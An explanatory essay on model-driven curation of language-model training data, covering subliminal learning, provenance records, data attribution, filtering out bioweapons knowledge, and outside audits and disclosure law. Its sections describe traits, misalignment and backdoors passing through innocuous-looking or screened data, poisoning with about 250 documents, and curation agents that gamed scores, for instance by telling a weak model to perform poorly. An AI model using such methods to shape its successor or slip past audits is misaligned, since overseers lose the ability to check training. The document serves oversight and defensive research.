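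*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that model collapse is inevitable with synthetic data alone, but that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. In an experiment with diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that the output stayed stable when each round used 90% fresh real data. That figure may not apply to language models.

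A developer who rewrites pages has an easy remedy, since the original pages are still on disk. Text collected from today's web is harder to fix. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that most remedies assume a developer who controls the loop, knows which model wrote the text, or has labels. Someone crawling the web has no such control, knowledge, or labels. Crawls from before chatbots became common are safe but contain nothing about recent events.

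Varied text is also hard to generate. Tripto and colleagues compared more than 2 million human comments with output from 35 models, and the human comments varied most. Sampling more randomly from a single model barely increased variety. Using several models and assigning each a different angle increased it much more, although each additional model added less. Models from the same company produced more similar text than models from different companies, which supports Reflection's practice of using several open models to write its midtraining data.

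### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered a way for traits to spread that a content filter can't see, and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which goes roughly like this:

1. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves an animal, such as owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
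3. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A "student", which is the same model without the prompt, fine-tunes on the remaining lists.
5. The researchers ask the student to name its favorite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that student models in the original experiment chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Broadly misaligned behavior also passed to student models through numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations.

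Filtering failed because no single list of numbers refers to owls. The signal is in which numbers the teacher tends to pick, or in how it combines them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only their frequencies. In small Pythia models, students still picked up 40% to 92% of the preference. In the larger OLMo models, they picked up 5% to 36%, so the order of the numbers probably matters more there.

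Gisler and colleagues ran a version that is much closer to data curation. Their teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, was prompted to love an animal and paraphrased sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model removed unfaithful paraphrases, and a keyword filter removed animal words. Students trained on the rest chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher, and eagles 11.1 points more often. For three other animals the effect was small or not statistically significant. When the source sentences insulted dolphins, the preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Comparing each rewritten page with its source catches altered facts, but it would therefore miss this transfer of preferences.

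### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to get the effect when the teacher and the student were different models, and they offered a mathematical reason. Here is a simplified version. Suppose both models start from the same parameters θ₀ and the trait moves the teacher to θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. The student trains to match the teacher's output f on some input x by reducing

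½ ‖ f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ‖²

Its first step is approximately ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size and J describes how the output responds to each parameter. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η ‖JΔ‖²

Whatever the input, imitating the teacher moves the student toward the teacher's trait or leaves it where it was. The same parameter change Δ would have no particular meaning in a model with different starting parameters.

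Later experiments found that a shared starting point helps a great deal but isn't necessary. Tang and colleagues trained many students on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and counted a success when a student's preference for that animal exceeded that of every control student.

| Teacher and student | Share of runs that succeeded | Median gain in those runs, percentage points |
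|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Other groups also found that traits transfer poorly between model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model trained on the same million number lists from a Qwen model that favored cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen. Ordinary prose, which makes up most of a pretraining corpus, seems to carry traits between model families better than numbers do.

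The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, and that it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It weakened when the system prompt changed between training and testing. One student model's answers favored wolves 50.4% of the time with the original prompt and 12.9% of the time with no system prompt. Tang and colleagues got transfer with full fine-tuning, but in a model of only 160 million parameters. However, *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports transfer of more complex traits, including a hidden backdoor and a tendency to hack in an agent's environment, although the results were sensitive to the exact setup. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that a trait passed down a chain of models faded slowly but did not disappear.

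All of these students were already trained when the experiment began. A model at the start of pretraining has random parameters, so it shares no starting point with its curator. It would also learn such signals poorly. When Tang and colleagues tested saved copies from different stages of pretraining, early copies picked up little even from teachers that passed the preference on strongly to later copies. Hidden transmission is therefore more likely in midtraining or post-training, especially if a developer continues training a model on its own output.

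### When the curator has a motive

A curator can narrow a corpus, favor text like its own, or pass on one of its traits without a bad motive. Motive matters when people would remove the trait if they saw it, because a curator trying to pass it on would then have a reason to choose text that looks harmless.

A curator might pass on its traits just by selecting data, without writing any. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that selecting existing examples by one model's scores can make other models more sycophantic or misaligned, even when those models have a different starting point. The examples were preference data for post-training, so it is unclear whether the same would work on web pages. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass a safety screen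 and still make a model misaligned.

The published curation loops contain no sign of an agent trying to shape its successor. Their agents did take shortcuts to raise a score. In Meta's system, for example, some told the weak model to perform poorly. But an agent that changes the data to raise a score can still pass on traits that nobody measured.

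## What developers can still know and decide

A person reading 250 words a minute gets through about 20,000 tokens an hour, or 40 million in a working year. Liang's Atlantic-CC has 17.1 trillion tokens, so reading it once would take one person more than 400,000 working years. Developers couldn't read all their data when people wrote the filters either, but they could read the filtering rules.

Reading a random sample of documents reveals common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If a fault affects a share p of documents, a sample of n documents misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. Someone who reads 3,000 documents and finds no case of the fault can therefore be 95% confident that it affects at most one document in 1,000. With a million documents the limit falls to three per million, which still allows 30,000 cases in a corpus of ten billion.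 *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a chosen phrase triggers) in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A random million documents out of ten billion would include at least one of those 250 about 2.5% of the time.

One person would also need 33 years to read a million documents. Marin's documents average about 1,350 tokens, going by Held's totals, so a person can read about 120 a day. A language model could read them quickly, but the limit would then depend on how often the model recognizes the fault. If it misses half the cases, the limit rises from three per million to six.

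### Records of what went in

Developers can keep records that cover every document, not just a sample. Besides the manifest of a run, these can include a provenance record of where each document came from, what changed in it and what made the change.

CuratorKIT, the post-training tool from Bhattacharjee and colleagues that logs a reason for each rejection, keeps such a record for every sample. Each step that handles a sample adds its name and version, the time, a fingerprint of the settings and any notes. After each run, the tool saves the rejected samples, the counts for each stage and fingerprints of all the output files. The file of counts, called a manifest, doesn't list the documents, so a pretraining team would need to add that list.

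A pretraining record would also have to cover more kinds of change. Yu and colleagues' cleaning model, ReScraper, can keep a page as it is, cut noisy lines, delete the page or rewrite it. The record should include any lines the model cuts. For a rewrite, it should include fingerprints of the original and rewritten texts and the versions of the model and the specification. If each document had five entries of 200 bytes, records for ten billion documents would take up 10 terabytes, about a fifth as much as the text.

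With such records, a developer can find every page that a faulty filter handled or every text that a particular model wrote. Knowing which model wrote a text matters because of subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through text that looks harmless. When owners withdraw files, as they do from Stack v3, a manifest with fingerprints at least lets a developer list exactly what is missing.

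Records don't show whether a document is true or what a model will learn from it. The reason a language model gives for deleting a page may not be why it deleted the page. An agent with write access to the log could also leave things out, so the program that builds the training set should write the log, and the agent should only be able to read it.

### Reading the policy

A person can read a short curation policy in full. Both winning AutoData recipes that Meng and colleagues published take fewer than 20 lines of pseudocode. The one that won on task scores fills half the budget at random. For the other half, it draws twice as many candidates as it needs and keeps the higher-scoring half. The score favors fluent, varied text of at least medium length, with some randomness added.

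Each candidate's score also includes the average score of its neighbors in the pool's file order. This helps only if neighboring documents come from similar sources. In a shuffled pool it would add noise, so a reviewer should ask about file order before anyone reuses the recipe on another corpus. Benchmark results on the original pool wouldn't reveal the problem.

Reviewing revisions should usually be quick, since agents like those in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* mostly make small adjustments.

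Developers can't tell from reading the code how good its inputs are. Both AutoData recipes use perplexity from a small Qwen model, for example, and the code doesn't show which dialects that model predicts poorly. Developers learn even less from reading a specification that a language model follows. The specification may be a few sentences long, but the model's decisions also depend on billions of parameters and, in Liang's case, on the cascade. Developers have to sample those decisions to check whether they match the specification.

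### Tracing an answer back to the corpus

After training, a developer may want to start from something the model wrote and find where it came from. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that does this for the open OLMo models, whose training data is public. It works in three steps:

1. Before anyone asks a question, the system sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it, much as a dictionary sorts its entries.
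2. For each position in the model's answer, one lookup in this index finds the longest passage that also appears word for word in the training text.
3. The system keeps the passages least likely to match by chance, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It fetches up to ten documents for each and ranks them by the words they share with the conversation.

The index covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, and a trace takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length. The system runs on one machine with 40 terabytes of fast disk and no GPUs. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens for its 7-billion-parameter model, which would need an index about a third larger. An index of Atlantic-CC would need roughly 150 terabytes. Storage should therefore not stop a well-funded developer from running such an index for its own models.

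The matches are often only loosely related to the answer. On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o rated the relevance of the top document at 1.82 on average. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer. If a model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the system can show pages with the same words, but the model may have learned the fact from other pages that worded it differently.

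Small edits are enough to break a trace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this by renaming identifiers in code, such as variables, and then searching for the original. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name splits a long match into short pieces that many documents share.

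Rewritten documents cause a similar problem. If a curator turned a forum thread into a tutorial, a trace can lead to the tutorial but not to the thread, so the developer needs the provenance record to find the original.

### Estimating which documents mattered

Influence functions try to measure cause. They estimate how a model's loss on some text would change if the model had trained without a given document. Since nobody can retrain once per document, the method uses gradients from the finished model:

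I(z, q) = ∇ℓ(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here z is the training document, q is the output in question, and ℓ is the loss. H describes how the training loss curves around the final parameters. The score is high when learning from z moves the parameters in a direction that also improves the prediction of q. For a language model, H is far too large to compute, so every practical method approximates it.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether methods that score training text give the right text the highest scores. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the sentences that showed some property and once without them. They then kept the test questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right. For those questions, a good method should rank the removed sentences highest.

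The results depended heavily on the property. For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences showed the pattern. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the figure was 30%, while a keyword search got 100%. For facts, such as which country Paris is in, it was at most 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for factual questions mentioned only one of the two names in the fact. Many of the misses were related to the question, such as a sentence about a boy who hurt his knee for a question about a boy who hurt himself. These figures also come from comparing a right answer with a matching wrong one, and a developer investigating a strange output may not have such a pair.

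Estimates of which documents taught a model a fact get worse when many documents repeat that fact, and web text repeats most facts many times. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that one popular method found fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Another method's share fell from 0.70 to 0.45.

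Part of the cause is the loss function. If the model gives a token probability p, then

∇(ordinary loss) = (1 − p) × ∇(negative log-odds)

so a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence counts for only a hundredth of what it would count with log-odds. The token that states the fact is often one of these. Using log-odds, and scoring each document by its few highest-scoring tokens only, raised the share of right documents by 35 to 72 points across several methods. Nobody seems to have repeated this test on a pretraining corpus.

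Curators add and remove groups of documents, but the scores of single documents don't add up to the group's value, since the tenth copy of a page teaches a model less than the first. In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) subtract a penalty when the documents in a group resemble each other. They checked their predictions by retraining a 50-million-parameter model on different subsets of a 10-billion-token pool. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results averaged 0.36, compared with 0.17 for the best earlier method, but even 0.36 is too weak to justify removing a large part of a corpus without a trial run.

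The public tests are also much smaller than real training runs. *STRIDE* (2026) handles a model with 1.38 billion parameters and 18.2 billion training tokens, about a thousandth of Atlantic-CC. It takes under ten hours, at a size where some rival methods could not finish. *LoRIF* (2026) handles a model with 70 billion parameters, but only for the 3.8 million examples used to fine-tune it.

Even a good estimate of how training data influenced a model can be a poor guide to what changing the data will do. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a small model that wrote toxic text. Dropping the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by 10% at most.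 Dropping half of them reduced it by 33% but made the model 21% worse at predicting ordinary text. Scoring single tokens, and penalizing the model during training for the worst clusters, cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

*Bergson* (2026) also found a clear signal at the token level. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly about biosecurity, then repeated the fine-tuning without the 10% of tokens that scored as most influential. The loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

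Matlin and colleagues still think influence estimates should guide pretraining, but mainly as a source of ideas. A developer would look for what the influential documents have in common, turn that into a rule, and test the rule on new data against selectors that need less compute, giving each method the same total compute. They accept that their position is wrong if such rules don't perform better. For now, an influence score is a reasonable way to choose which documents to read first.

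### Retraining and testing

The direct way to find out what a model learned from a slice of data is to train another model without that slice. At full scale that costs too much, so developers would use smaller proxy models. A copy branched from a partly trained model won't work, because it has already learned from the slice.

Retraining can also give a less clear answer than expected. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that showed a grammar pattern, accuracy in the larger models fell to chance or below for three of the four patterns. But when they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names in a fact, and many that mentioned only one, accuracy on facts that the corpus supported fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% in one model and from 20.5% to 17.3% in the other. The models could probably guess many answers from related text, and the filter must have missed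 some mentions. A few answers improved, because removing Warsaw from the text took away a wrong answer that had been competing with Prague.

Developers can test how the finished model behaves without knowing how the curator's choices caused that behavior, but they can only test for what somebody thought to check. The models that Souly and colleagues backdoored write normally until the trigger phrase appears, so an ordinary benchmark would miss the backdoor.

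A weak test can also lead a developer to think that removing a subject from the corpus failed when it worked. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on a widely used test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

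### What people can decide in advance

People have the most control over the choices they make before the curator starts, and these are few enough to make by hand. The most important are the goal and the held-out tests that measure it, which belong with the frozen files. People should also decide in advance which losses they would accept, because a search that uses only an average score will make trades like Poolside's without anyone approving them. Matlin and colleagues suggest setting separate limits in advance for neighboring abilities, safety and general language modeling.

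Developers can also review sources and licenses by hand. Held's catalog has 152 sources for 18.71 billion documents, and a person who spent an hour on each source would finish in about four weeks. Most of the tokens come from a handful of open-source labs, so a reviewer who started with those would cover most of the corpus in the first few days. An agent could read the license terms first and flag the doubtful ones for people to decide.

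Changes to the specification also need approval, and the length of an edit is a bad guide to its effect. Developers can measure the effect with the comparison that exposes ambiguous instructions, by running the old and new versions on the same 100,000 pages and counting the pages whose outcome changes. If 0.5% change, that is 500 pages in the test and 500 million in a pool of 100 billion. A person can read 100 of the 500 in a day. If they find no page that the new version handles worse, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% of the changed pages, or 15 million in the pool. Whoever approves the change should see that figure along with the new wording.

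### Keeping a subject out of the corpus

People can also decide what to exclude from a model's training data, as developers of biology models already do. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), developers trained the genome model Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, and the protein model ESM3-open without a large set of viral proteins.

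O'Brien and colleagues ran the most detailed public test of data filtering on language models. They wanted a model with knowledge of ordinary biology but not of the subjects most relevant to biological weapons. A language model first extracted key terms from about 24,000 papers on those subjects, and the pipeline flagged every training document containing at least two of them. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones to the training data. The classifier used about 0.83% as much compute as training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100s, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per GPU-hour.

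O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. On the weapons-related questions, they did no better than chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the others.

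Filtering also held up well against attempts to put the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on relevant papers for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the models still knew much less than the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. But the attack took only 17 hours on two GPUs, so a determined attacker could run it for longer. The researchers think good data would be harder to get than computing power, since their set of papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

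The filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt included a passage with the answer, and a model with a search tool could find such passages itself. A post-training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of the subject helped against supplied passages, but no defense withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. Adding documents with false biology didn't improve on filtering, and in many cases it raised the filtered models' scores.

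Removing bad behavior seems to be harder than removing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite other experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. Tice and colleagues' results fit this fairly well, since adding examples of a well-behaved AI changed their models much more than removing text about AI did.

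Later work has made exclusion stronger and more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens instead of whole documents, with medicine standing in for a dangerous subject. This removed as much medical ability as document filtering and harmed other abilities less. The effect grew with model size, and they estimate that their largest model learned medicine as if it had 1/7,000 of the compute. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and repeatedly pushed the model away from medical text during pretraining. At 1 billion parameters, undoing this took more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing filtering alone.

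An agent that curates for benchmark scores has an incentive to undo an exclusion, because the excluded papers would probably raise biology scores. Developers should therefore freeze the exclusion filter. They should also run it on the finished training set as well as the original pool, since an agent that can import or write text may reintroduce the excluded subject.

### A second curator and an untouched share

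A second curator built on a different model can reveal faults that the first one misses. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes such an audit of programming tasks, in which Claude and GPT models screened the tasks, wrote and ran code as evidence for their verdicts, and reviewed each other's work. Two team members labeled a sample without using AI or seeing the models' verdicts, and the team is releasing every prompt and verdict. Running code settles many disagreements about programming tasks, but there is usually no such test for web pages, so people would have to read the pages on which the curators disagree.

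Two curators also make it possible to estimate how many faults both of them missed. Suppose each checks the same 100,000 pages for altered facts. The first flags 800 pages, the second flags 600, and 480 pages are on both lists. All of these numbers are invented. The second curator caught 480 of the first one's 800, or 60%. If it catches 60% of all faults, its 600 implies about 1,000 faults in total:

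total ≈ (800 × 600) / 480 = 1,000

Together the curators found 920 different faulty pages, so about 80 remain. The estimate assumes that every flag is correct and that the two make independent mistakes. Two models that learned from much the same web text will miss some of the same faults, so the true number remaining is probably higher. Choosing models from different companies should reduce this overlap.

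Developers can easily compare the model's selection with an untouched random share of the pool. AutoData's random sample came from an already cleaned corpus, so it couldn't show what the cleaning had removed. To see that, a developer has to set the share aside before any quality filter runs.

The developer can train a proxy on the share to measure how much the curation helps, and run the curator on the same pages to see what it drops. A million random pages would include about 5,000 in a dialect that makes up 0.5% of the web. From those, the developer could estimate the fraction of the dialect that the curator keeps to within about 1.4 percentage points, which is more than precise enough to notice that most of the dialect is disappearing.

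### A checklist for one curation run

Suppose a developer wants a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. The pool has 100 billion web pages and 150 other datasets. A language model cleans the pages by following a specification, and an agent writes the policy that selects them. The times are rough estimates for one person who reads 120 documents a day.

1. Write down the goal, the budget and the largest acceptable loss on each benchmark. Choose at least two benchmarks that the agent will never see, and freeze the scoring code. (3 days)
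2. Check the owner, license and a few samples of each of the 150 datasets, and remove any without clear permission. (19 days)
3. Choose the excluded subjects and build a test for each one. Make sure that picking the longest answer doesn't pass it. (5 days)
4. Set aside 100 million random pages, 0.1% of the pool, before any quality filter runs. Remove only copies, benchmark questions and excluded subjects from them.
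5. For every change to the specification, compare the old and new versions on the same 100,000 pages and read 100 of the pages that changed. Reject the change if it handles more pages worse than better. (9 days for ten changes)
6. Have a model from another company check 100,000 pages, estimate how many faults both models missed, and read 200 of the disagreements. (2 days)
7. When the search ends, read the winning policy line by line. Rebuild part of the corpus from the logged code and compare its fingerprints with the manifest. (1 day)
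8. Read 3,000 random documents from the corpus and 600 from the discarded pages. If a fault turns up in more than a handful, trace it to the step that caused it and rerun that step. (30 days)
9. Train 1-billion-parameter proxies on 100 billion tokens each from the new corpus, the previous corpus and the random pages, three times each. The nine runs cost about $7,500. If the new corpus doesn't win by more than the spread between identical runs, don't start the large run.
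10. Test the finished model on the hidden benchmarks and the excluded subjects. Test the subjects again with a relevant passage in the prompt, and again after fine-tuning. (5 days)

The work takes about 75 person-days, or five weeks for a team of three. More than a third of that time is spent reading random documents, and a team in a hurry could do some of the reading while the model trains. But the team has to choose the hidden benchmarks and set aside the random pages before curation starts.

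## What outside auditors can check

Most of the checks in that list use files that never leave the developer's company. What outside auditors can find out depends mostly on how much access they get, whether they are regulators, university researchers, or novelists who want to know if a model trained on their books.

### Published documents

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of what they trained each model on. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they fill in. The summary covers every stage of training. If a provider trains a model on more data, it has to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data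 makes a material difference.

The Commission gained the power to enforce this on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office can also demand documents and order corrections, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office will check whether a summary is complete, but not whether a particular book or article was in the corpus.

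The form is easiest to judge when filled in, so this example uses its real fields with answers from an invented developer. The developer trains on 12 trillion tokens. An agent chose 8 trillion of them from Common Crawl, a small model rewrote 3 trillion tokens of other Common Crawl pages, and 1 trillion are licensed books and news.

| Field in the EU template | The developer's answer | What a reader still doesn't know |
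|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | Whether it was 12 trillion or 50 trillion |
| Languages | Mostly English, with all 24 official EU languages | How much of each language the agent dropped |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, 2014 to 2026, with a link; parts selected automatically for quality | What counted as quality, and which pages failed |
| Licensed datasets | Yes, text | Who licensed them, and how much text they hold |
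| The developer's own crawlers | None | Which websites the pages came from |
| Data from users | None | Nothing, if the answer is true |
| Synthetic data | Yes, text, with the name of the rewriting model | The prompts, the share of the corpus, and any facts the model changed |
| Removal of illegal content | Keyword lists and a classifier | What else the filters removed |

A reader would not learn from this that an agent chose the text. The only hint is the phrase "selected automatically", which appears because the template has developers describe their general approach to selection when they use part of a large public dataset.

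A company that crawls the web itself has to list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content it took. A small company has to list only the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. A company that takes the same pages from Common Crawl doesn't have to list any domains, because Common Crawl counts as a public dataset. A company has to name a public dataset only if it holds more than 3% of all the public data of its kind. At most 33 datasets can pass that threshold, so a project with 152 of them, like Marin, could describe at least 119 in general terms.

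Rewritten text is also hard to classify. The template treats text as synthetic if a developer trains directly on another model's output, but it exempts the use of AI "to clean or enrich data". A tutorial that a model wrote from a forum thread looks synthetic, but a page from which a model removed one phone number could count as synthetic or cleaned. A developer that wants to disclose less has a reason to describe most of its rewriting as cleaning.

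These gaps are mostly deliberate. The Commission designed the summary to help people with legal rights in the data, such as copyright owners, and it says that the template protects the details of how providers curate their data. Providers don't have to disclose the mixture, and the field on illegal content explicitly excludes selection meant to make a model more capable. The Commission also recommends, but does not require, that providers tell copyright owners on request whether they scraped a particular site, which would help the novelist more than the form does.

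California's AB 2013 requires less detail than the EU template, but it has a useful requirement that the template lacks: developers must disclose whether they cleaned or processed their data, and why. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the law's 12 topics, which also include the datasets' sources or owners, the number and kinds of data points, licensing, personal information, collection dates and synthetic data. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers generative systems released to Californians since 2022, except some security, aviation and defense systems. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably sue under its Unfair Competition Law.

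In practice, developers have described their training data in broad terms. OpenAI's disclosure, for example, groups its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. A developer asked why it cleaned its data could truthfully answer "to improve quality and remove personal information", which would give an auditor almost nothing to check.

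xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general in December 2025 over the state's training data disclosure law, arguing that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). xAI says the law compels speech, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets. A district judge refused to block enforcement on March 4, finding that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, heard the appeal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, so the law still applies. At the hearing, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Lawfare expects the case to influence how courts treat other AI transparency laws.

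### The finished model

An auditor who can query the model can try to find out what it trained on without the developer's help. The usual method, membership inference, estimates whether a particular text was in the training data. In the simplest version, the auditor measures the model's loss on the text and guesses that the model trained on it if the loss is below a threshold. This requires the probability the model gives each token, which many commercial services don't provide.

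Tests of whether a model was trained on a given text have high error rates. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares a set of existing methods by the chance that each ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, where guessing gives 0.5. Most scored between 0.56 and 0.59. When allowed false alarms on 10% of unseen texts, the best of them caught 17.5% of the training texts. These were fine-tuned models, and detecting pretraining texts should be harder still.

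Suppose the novelist's publisher tests 1,000 articles, of which the model trained on 100. At those rates, the test correctly flags about 17 of the 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900, so only about one flag in six is correct. A flag on a single article is far too unreliable to justify accusing anyone.

Testing a whole collection works better than testing a single document. For a newspaper with 10,000 articles, the test should flag about 1,750 if the model trained on all of them and about 1,000 if it trained on none, and chance would move the count by only about 30. But the 10% false-alarm rate has to hold for that newspaper. If its prose is easier to predict than the texts the auditor used for calibration, the test could flag 1,750 articles the model never saw. A good comparison would use articles by the same writers that could not have been in the corpus, but an auditor will rarely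 have enough of them.

*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) explains why the signal that a document was in the training data is so weak after pretraining. A model may be trained on a document only once among trillions of tokens, so the document leaves little trace. Stronger tests train comparable "shadow" models to learn how a model responds to text it was trained on, but this is hardly possible when the corpus is unknown and the model is huge. Web text is also repetitive, so an article outside the training data may share many passages with articles in it.

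Rewriting the training data makes membership inference tests even less reliable. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) had GPT-4 paraphrase texts from the training data, and under strict thresholds the tests mostly classed the paraphrases as unseen. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) tested models trained on paraphrases, which is the case relevant to model-curated corpora. The researchers paraphrased the training data and fine-tuned a separate model on each version. The tests performed much worse, although the models' internal representations of meaning stayed stable.

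So if a curator turned the novelist's essay into a tutorial, a test for her essay in the training data would probably find nothing. That result would be correct in the narrow sense that the model never saw her words, but it still learned from her work, which is what she wanted to know about.

A better way to test for rewritten text would be to look for facts, since many survive rewriting, as Jiang and colleagues found with their invented companies. A site owner could publish a harmless invented detail, such as a street that doesn't exist, and later ask models about it. The detail could survive even if the rewrite erased every distinctive phrase. But a model would rarely learn anything from one page among billions, and a careful curator might remove the detail as an error.

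Auditors can learn more about the corpus as a whole than about individual documents. Mansour and Heckel's classifier could usually identify which filtered corpus a model had trained on from the text the model wrote. Tests like those of O'Brien and colleagues can show whether a model lacks knowledge of an excluded subject, but neither method can identify individual documents.

### The records

An auditor who sees the curation records doesn't have to guess how the data was chosen. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists the records a developer could attach to a model, including dataset versions, the sampling policy, code, software environment, random seeds, hardware and logs. A digital signature ties the records to the exact bytes of the model file, so nobody can swap in another model's records, but it doesn't show that the records are true.

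How much the auditor can reproduce depends on which records she has. With the manifest and the stored text, she can rebuild the corpus exactly and count anything in it. If the manifest contains only fingerprints, she can check whether a document she already has was in the corpus. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so for rewritten pages she also needs the provenance record, which contains the fingerprint of the original.

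An auditor can rerun the selection if she has the policy code, the candidate pool, the scores the code used and the random seeds. GPT-5.5's best recipe in the AutoData experiment draws most of its candidates at random, so a rerun with other seeds would choose mostly different documents.

An auditor can rerun the policies recorded in the agent's search log and compare the new scores with the logged ones. For all 200 policies from an AutoData search, this would cost about $270. Any policy whose logged score is far outside the spread between seeds deserves an explanation. Rerunning the agent itself would not reproduce the search. In Curation-Bench, even sessions with the same instructions ended with quite different scores.

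Attempts to reproduce a dataset often fail because of the models inside the pipeline. Developers sometimes call a model through an online service under a general name, and the vendor can change the weights behind that name or retire the model. If a new version agreed with the old one on 99% of keep-or-drop decisions, a rerun on 100 billion pages would still differ on a billion of them. If the model also rewrote pages, there would be far more mismatches, since almost every page would come out in slightly different words and fail the fingerprint check. The auditor couldn't tell whether a mismatch came from a changed model or a false record.

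If developers rewrite data with an open model and record the fingerprint of its weights, auditors can mostly reproduce the rewriting. Storing the output is safer, because sampling and small hardware differences can still change the text. The 3 trillion rewritten tokens in the hypothetical corpus would take up about 12 terabytes, and storing them would cost very little compared with training.

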